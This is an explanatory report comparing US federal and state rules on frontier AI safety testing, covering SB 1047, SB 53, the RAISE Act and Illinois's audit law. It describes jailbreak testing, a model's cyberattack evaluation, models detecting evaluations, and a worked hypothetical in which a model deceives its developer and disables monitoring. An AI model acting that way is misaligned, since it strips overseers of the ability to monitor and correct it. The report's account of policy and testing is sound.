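# How US state and federal approaches to AI safety testing differ, and why they diverge

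## What AI safety testing is, and how state and federal policy came apart

AI safety testing examines whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or help a person cause it, and whether the protections around the model work. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies do most of this testing on their own models. Outside specialists and government institutes do some, usually because a company has given them access.

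No single US law governs AI safety testing. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. The federal executive branch relies on voluntary tests and occasionally intervenes against a particular model, while Congress debates a national law. In 2023 the positions were nearly reversed. The White House had ordered developers to hand over their test results, and no state had a law on frontier models.

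### What testers look for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could help cause a catastrophe, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Testers sometimes use a version of the model without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran one such evaluation on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute had built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and it estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber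 capabilities* that the model took over the whole network in three attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

The simulated network was an easier target than most real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access, but would not say whether it could get through a well-defended one. A later version completed the attack in six out of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Such results apply only to the version tested, which is a problem for any rule that requires a single test before release.

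Test results can determine who gets access to a model. Anthropic's own tests found that Mythos Preview could, unaided, discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and the company gave it only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. No rule required this restriction, and Anthropic noted in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, that its own safety policy didn't require it either. Axios also reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The tests clearly shaped the release, but it is harder to tell whether they prevented a wider one.

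Safeguard tests measure how hard it is for a user to get at any dangerous abilities a model has. Testers try to misuse the model by looking for a "jailbreak", a technique that makes it comply with requests it should refuse, and they measure the time and effort an expert needs to find one. The AI Security Institute has found jailbreaks that work across many kinds of harmful request in every system it has tested. But the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A capability evaluation alone would not show that improvement, since the second model might be just as capable in biology as the first.

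To audit a developer's procedures, an auditor reads internal documents, checks who is responsible for what, and reports whether the developer did what its safety plan or the law required. The auditor can do this without running the model, so a developer with a poor safety plan can still get a clean audit.

### Testing, disclosing and answering for harm

Laws on frontier AI draw on three duties. A duty to test requires a developer to evaluate its model, usually before release. A duty to disclose requires it to report what it did and what it found. The report may be public, which exposes the company to criticism, or confidential to an agency, which gives officials information that outsiders cannot check. A duty to answer for harm requires the developer to pay penalties or damages when harm occurs.

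Each can exist without the others. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Analysts for the California Assembly said it prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that does little testing can comply with such a rule by describing its testing accurately. A pure liability rule instead leaves the choice of tests to the company and relies on the fear of a lawsuit to make it choose well.

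The duties also reinforce one another. A court can hold a company to its published safety plan, and test records help show whether the company was careful.

### Training compute and the 10^26 threshold

A legislature has to specify which AI models a law covers. Most American laws on frontier models do this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 order required owners to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take between eleven and twelve days to reach the threshold.

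Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and a high threshold spares universities and start-ups because only a few rich companies can afford the largest training runs. The specific figure is less well justified. It comes from Biden's order, whose section on reporting gives no reason for it. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that state legislators then adopted it.

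Public estimates put few models above the threshold of 10^26 operations. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI counted three in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25, the European Union's main threshold, and 10^26. Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed officials the month before, was not among the three, either because it fell below the threshold or because outsiders lacked the information to place it above. Such counts are a weak guide to who must comply, because outsiders have to estimate a figure that the developer knows.

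Critics feared that a fixed compute threshold would eventually cover routine models and miss small ones that reach dangerous abilities through more efficient methods, as Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) recount in *The State of State AI Law*. Biden's order partly allowed for this by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

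### What states, Congress and a president can each do

US states have a general power to pass public safety laws without federal permission. But federal law outranks state law, so Congress can displace a state rule by passing a statute. This is called preemption.

An executive order is weaker than a statute. It is a president's instruction to federal agencies, it must rest on powers that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president, and it cannot by itself repeal a state law. The next president can cancel it. A president who opposes a state's AI law can challenge it in court, ask Congress to override it, or put conditions on federal money where statutes allow. According to CSIS, President Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to sue over state AI laws and outlined limits on funding for states with "onerous" ones.

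### Company promises and the Seoul commitments

Companies wrote the first rules on frontier testing for themselves. A safety framework, in its original form, lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, commits the company to test for them, and sets out the protections required if a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The evaluation group METR lists a dozen such documents in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

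Governments then tried to make the practice widespread. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and more joined later. Each promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a framework by the next summit, in France. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no protection could keep the risk below the threshold, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

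On paper, that promise is stronger than most of the state laws that followed. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and there is no penalty for breaking the commitments. There was already reason to doubt that companies would keep them. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to give Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. A company can also rewrite its framework. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required a ruling on whether each model needed a given level of protection. The version adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, according to the company's Mythos system card.

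### Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration had by then added a legal duty to the voluntary commitments. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model above the compute threshold, which would apply until the department defined its own technical conditions. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and explain how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until federal guidance on such tests was ready, the reports had to include any results on biological weapons,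 software attacks, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself (Federal Register, 2023).

The reporting section mainly imposed a duty to disclose information to the government. It did not ban the release of a model that tested badly or create liability for harm.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature tried to impose all three duties at once with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Phillips-Robins and Singer call it the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. Wiener argued that governments usually act on technology too late. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," he told TechCrunch, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed him.

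The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with some costly modifications of them. Its duties, in the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), followed the life of a model:

- Before training, the developer had to write a safety plan with a testing procedure and build the means for a full shutdown.
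- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

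The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million minimum, the penalty for a first violation could reach $10 million.

The shutdown duty worried people who publish models openly, because a developer can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. The final text partly addressed this by limiting the duty to models and copies that the developer controls. People also objected to the liability rules and to the requirement that cloud companies check their customers.

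California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, and so applied strict standards to basic functions as well as high-risk ones. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

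The first objection is reasonable, but the bill allowed some flexibility. A state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year from 2027. The $100 million cost threshold would have stayed, however, so a dangerous model that cost less would have escaped regulation whatever the agency decided. The second objection reflects a deeper disagreement about what to regulate. Newsom wanted the law to take account of how models are used, while Wiener's bill regulated what a model could do, on the view that a model able to help build a weapon is dangerous whoever first deploys it.

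Newsom remained open to state action, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which stressed transparency. The bills that followed in California and New York dropped the shutdown requirement.

### The revocation and what followed

Trump revoked Biden's order less than four months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. He did so in *Executive Order 14148* (2025), where it is one of 78 entries in a list that also covers climate, health and immigration. The order gives no reason specific to AI. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that certain tasks in Trump's own AI order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's.

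With the order revoked and SB 1047 vetoed, neither Washington nor California had a frontier testing or reporting mandate of this kind in force. The states began to fill the gap first. The later turning points, with dates drawn mainly from CSIS, were:

- **Summer 2025:** the US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act; Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
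- **March 2026:** the White House publishes recommendations for a national AI law.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos Preview.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **12 June 2026:** the federal government issues an export-control directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- **Mid-2026:** Illinois approves SB 315.

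## California and New York: publish a safety plan and report incidents

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require much of what the leading AI companies had promised to do voluntarily. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. Much of their wording is identical, because New York passed a stricter version and then rewrote it to match California's law.

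### The case for compulsory disclosure

The fullest argument for this approach comes from an expert report that Newsom commissioned, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any particular bill. It proposed a "trust but verify" policy, in which the state relies on developers' knowledge of their own models but makes sure that outsiders can check their claims.

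Developers know much more about their models than governments or customers do, and in 2024 they shared little of what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The developers averaged 47 percent for disclosing risks, 31 percent for measures to reduce those risks, and 15 percent for the effects of models in use.

The group also drew on the history of the tobacco and oil industries. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the evidence. The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on packets. Oil companies privately predicted global warming with some accuracy and played it down in public. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company with private knowledge of a danger can delay regulation for decades, and that a duty to disclose makes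 this harder. They do not accuse AI companies of the same conduct.

Disclosure also suits a technology that changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. Bommasani and colleagues call current methods of evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc", and cite new evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. If a legislature wrote a particular test into law, companies might have to keep running it after better tests had appeared, and passing it could give false reassurance. A law that binds each company to its own published plan avoids this, because the company can improve the plan without waiting for the legislature to amend the law.

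Waiting for better science also has drawbacks. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had identified the underlying weaknesses long before, but policymakers had dealt with incidents one at a time, and by then the insecure design was hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues want disclosure and incident reports partly to give governments evidence on whether stricter rules are necessary.

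Senator Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, put much of this reasoning into SB 53's opening findings. According to those findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but some reported too little to protect the public. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature.

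In New York the sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, emphasized competition more. While safety plans are voluntary, a careful company may fall behind a careless one. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, argued that a legal duty would remove the incentive to cut corners, and likened a powerful AI without safeguards to a car with no seatbelt. The comparison suited the bill he was defending, which banned unreasonably risky releases, better than it suits the final act. A seatbelt law specifies what carmakers must install, while the RAISE Act now lets each company describe its own safeguards.

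### Who and what SB 53 covers

The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), divides developers into two groups. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

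Those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines by both the size of the harm and its cause. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
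- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrow. If thousands of fraudsters used a model to steal a billion dollars in small sums, the losses would probably not count, because they would not come from one incident and people would be directing the thefts. An attack on a power grid might also fall outside the definition if a hacker closely guided the model through it. The statute also excludes information publicly available in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and falls in share prices.

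SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and places most of its duties on the companies with the most revenue, so it is open to much the same objection Newsom made to SB 1047. The legislature concedes in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law. The burden on developers changed more than the coverage did. Newsom's office presented the law as a way to build public trust while continuing to encourage innovation (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

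### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer's framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects. Four directly concern testing: how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies as a result, how it reviews those assessments and protections before a release or extensive internal use, and how it uses third parties to assess risks and protections. The other six are technical standards, the security of model weights, incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

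The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Every report must include basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses, languages, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps it took to follow its framework. The system cards that companies already publish can serve as these reports if they include the required information.

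SB 53 requires companies to disclose their testing, but it does not require their models to pass. It doesn't specify any tests or minimum scores, and it doesn't give any official the power to stop a release. A company must follow its own framework, so if it commits there to a biological-weapons evaluation before every release, skipping the evaluation breaks the law. But if the framework allows a model to be released after a bad result, the company can publish that result and release the model on the same day.

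An earlier, slightly stricter draft would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final law requires them only to describe how they approach the listed subjects, which leaves more room for general language.

Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not expressly give any agency the right to see that version. But it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

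Companies can also use a model extensively internally before they release it, and a report due at release would come too late to cover that period. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule.

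### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
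- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every category except deception requires harm to have occurred. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. It also would not have to file an incident report if a routine test showed that its model could help make a weapon. A large developer would include that finding in its transparency report, which may not be due for months. Deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exception makes sense because companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid such evaluations, but it further limits the early warning that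 California receives.

The public will not see the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the details.

SB 53 relies partly on employees to reveal what companies leave out. It protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for raising certain concerns with the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act; the law does not list journalists. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

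An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

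Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they face no civil penalty under SB 53 if they fail to report.

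The law's definitions also can't be updated quickly. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have revised the compute threshold itself.

### The New York bill of June 2025

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The version it approved, printed in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was closer to SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered smaller models trained on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

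The bill would have banned large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain crimes committed by a model acting without meaningful human involvement. Developers would not have needed permission to release a model, but the attorney general could have sought a court order against a developer that broke the rule, and the developer's own test results could have become evidence.

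The June bill also had stricter rules on records and incidents. A company had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and officials could ask for a copy of its safety plan with only the redactions that federal law required. The company had to report the theft of model weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

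Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The ban on risky releases was open to that criticism because the bill never defined how much risk was unreasonable, so developers would have had to guess what a court might decide. Hochul also used the memorandum to announce a new state office to receive incident reports, according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

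Legislators introduced the agreed changes on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes replaced almost all of the original text. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the requirement for repeatable test records, the wider definition of incidents and the separate rule on distilled models. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

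### The RAISE Act as amended

The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, adopts California's definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The framework covers the same ten subjects, and the transparency report has the same contents. But New York asks a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. That phrase, which is not in California's final law, could give officials grounds to reject a vague plan.

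New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has, so it can't safely wait until it has finished investigating. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

In New York, reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. This office has more power than its Californian counterpart. A company that wants a different schedule for its reports on internal use needs the office's agreement, whereas in California the company chooses the schedule. The office can also make rules, and may consider requiring more information, such as what a company learned after an incident. New York could therefore tighten its disclosure rules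 without passing a new law.

Large developers must also register with the office by filing a statement with their names, addresses and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50 percent or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or ownership of the model changes.

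Registered companies share the cost of running the scheme. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. The office collects information about the company but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so the scheme is registration rather than licensing.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations and has no whistleblower protections of its own. It exempts universities when they are doing academic research.

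Both states also let their agencies accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### Two developers and one incident

Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and release it in both states in 2027. Both are frontier developers because their models exceed the threshold. One had revenue of $600 million in 2026, counting its affiliates, so it is a large frontier developer. The other had $400 million and is not. Their duties would differ as follows.

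| Duty | Company with $600 million | Company with $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish, follow and review yearly in both states | None |
| Report at each release | Basic facts, risk assessments and results in both states | Basic facts in both states |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Both states, normally every three months | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to both states | Report to both states |
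| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk and on compliance with the framework | Banned on catastrophic risk |
| Staff who raise concerns | California: no retaliation, plus an anonymous channel | California: no retaliation |
| Ownership statement and fees | New York | None |
| Maximum civil penalty for the main duties | California: $1 million per violation. New York: $1 million, then $3 million | None specified |

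The models could be equally dangerous, but only the company with $600 million in revenue would have to publish what it knew about its model's catastrophic risks. A start-up with wealthy investors and few customers could stay in the category with fewer requirements as long as its revenue stayed low.

Suppose that during ordinary work inside the company, one of the models deceives its developer and disables part of the monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday 3 March 2027, engineers have enough evidence to reasonably believe this has happened. They confirm it at noon on Friday 5 March.

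On the cautious reading, New York's 72 hours start on Wednesday, so the report is due by 9 a.m. on Saturday 6 March. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. The deadline is 18 March if Wednesday's evidence counts as discovery, or 20 March if discovery means Friday's confirmation. If the engineers find that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours from that discovery to alert an appropriate authority.

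These deadlines are the same for both companies. If the model had behaved this way in an evaluation designed to provoke deception, neither company would have had to file an incident report in either state.

### When companies set their own standard

Critics can object that these laws let companies write the rules they must follow and then weaken them. Neither law sets a minimum standard for frameworks. A developer whose new model fell short of its framework could change the framework, release the model, and publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days later. Until then, it would run some legal risk, because leaving the old framework on its website could count as a misleading statement about compliance.

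Supporters can answer that a company could break its Seoul commitments without penalty, whereas the laws now require it to keep a promise or publicly withdraw it and explain why. California also gives some legal protection to employees who know that their company is ignoring its framework and report it. Legislators can compare the published frameworks, learn which practices work, and make the best ones compulsory. Both laws leave other legal duties in place, so a company with a weak framework can still face an ordinary negligence claim.

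This is a good answer to the worry that companies will abandon their plans in secret. It is less convincing if companies weaken their plans openly, especially if several do so at once and none stands out. Gounardes's argument about competition is also somewhat weaker, because a company may still gain an advantage by writing a less demanding framework than its rivals.

Penalties for breaking a framework may encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic's policy moved towards overall judgements of risk in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. An attorney general would find it harder to prove that a company had broken such a standard, though the timing does not show that the law caused the change.

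Bommasani and colleagues had warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent checks on what companies claim. California and New York require large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but a company could comply by reporting that it involved none. Earlier drafts in both states required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 in California, but legislators removed that requirement before the final votes.

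## Illinois: have an outside auditor check the safety plan

Illinois adds an outside audit to the duties that California and New York impose. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, known as SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks. The auditor does not have to test the model. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and no other state has such a rule in effect or due to take effect.

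### The case for verification

A published safety framework does little good if only the developer can tell whether it was followed. California requires developers to follow their frameworks, but the evidence that they did so is in their internal records. The attorney general can't sue until someone discovers a breach, and that will often depend on an employee willing to come forward. The law firm Akerman notes that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying compliance.

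Penalties deter little when detection is unlikely. Suppose a company is deciding whether to skip an expensive evaluation, and it would have a 5 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The expected penalty is $50,000. If a yearly audit raises the chance of discovery to 60 percent, the expected penalty rises to $600,000, even though the maximum penalty is the same. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds for any penalty that depends on someone discovering a breach.

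Audits can also help careful companies. If every developer publishes a similar framework, customers and officials can't easily tell which developers follow their own, so a company that pays for thorough testing gets little credit for it. Investors have the same difficulty with company accounts, which is one reason listed companies need outside auditors.

Newsom's expert group had called for "independent risk assessment", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without assessing the risk.

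### What SB 315 requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk in essentially the same way as California's law. Its framework covers the same ten subjects. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents matches New York's, and the protections for employees largely follow California's.

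The duties start in stages:

- **1 January 2027:** the act takes effect. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, renew it every year and share the cost of running the scheme.
- **1 January 2028:** large developers must publish and follow a framework, and the audit duty begins. A company that qualifies as a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.
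- **1 January 2029:** the state's emergency management agency must deliver its first annual summary of incidents.

The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first results until late 2028 or after.

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

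The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on site or restricting notes and copies.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act still allows the redactions, so an attorney general would need some other legal power to obtain the hidden passages. The developer must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

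The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They also apply to a developer that fails to have an audit. Only the attorney general can sue for them.

Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own, but only if that standard includes equivalent incident reporting and independent audits. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal standard would also violate Illinois law. Akerman points out that the state could therefore enforce federal requirements that federal officials had decided not to enforce.

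### What the auditor examines

SB 315 lists what an audit report must contain and leaves the method largely to the auditor. Take a company whose framework promises three things: a biological-weapons evaluation before every release, approval of the result by a named executive, and extra safeguards if the model crosses a set threshold. An audit would probably go as follows:

1. The auditor reads the full framework, including any versions that the company replaced during the year. It checks that the framework covers the ten required subjects and that the company published any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
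2. For each release, the auditor looks for the evaluation's date and result, the executive's approval, and evidence that any promised safeguards were in place.
3. The auditor compares these records with the company's public reports, to see whether the company left out or misdescribed a result. It also checks the reasons for any redactions.
4. The auditor assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the authority to carry it out.
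5. The lead auditor signs a report on whether the company "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations and explain them, and it must also disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

If the company released a model without running the evaluation, the auditor should record a deviation even if the model was harmless. Suppose instead that the company ran the evaluation, the model crossed the threshold, and the company added the safeguards it had promised. The auditor would find no fault, even if a skilled user could get around those safeguards in an hour. Someone would have to attack the model to discover that weakness, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

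Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill and acknowledges this limit. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), he says a company could do everything in its framework "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants outsiders to judge a model's risks and whether it is ready for release.

The audit is also limited to the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and public statements, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the act's obligations generally. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor need not establish whether the company met it. However, the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and an auditor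 who checks that procedure may well find an incident that the company did not report.

A vague framework leaves the auditor with little to check. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the example of a developer that writes "we may also solicit external expert input". The developer keeps that promise whether or not it consults anyone. Penalties already give developers an incentive to promise less, and audits could add to it. The center, which supports the law, wants developers to write concrete frameworks and suggests that the state publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

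### How the audit clause survived

In California, an Assembly committee added annual audits to SB 53 in July 2025. The committee's analysts said the audits would start only in 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said companies would define their own protocols, make them public, "and then they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

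The clause lasted less than two months. By September, the analysts listed its removal and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it.

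As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general. The final law includes neither requirement. The NYU center blames negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

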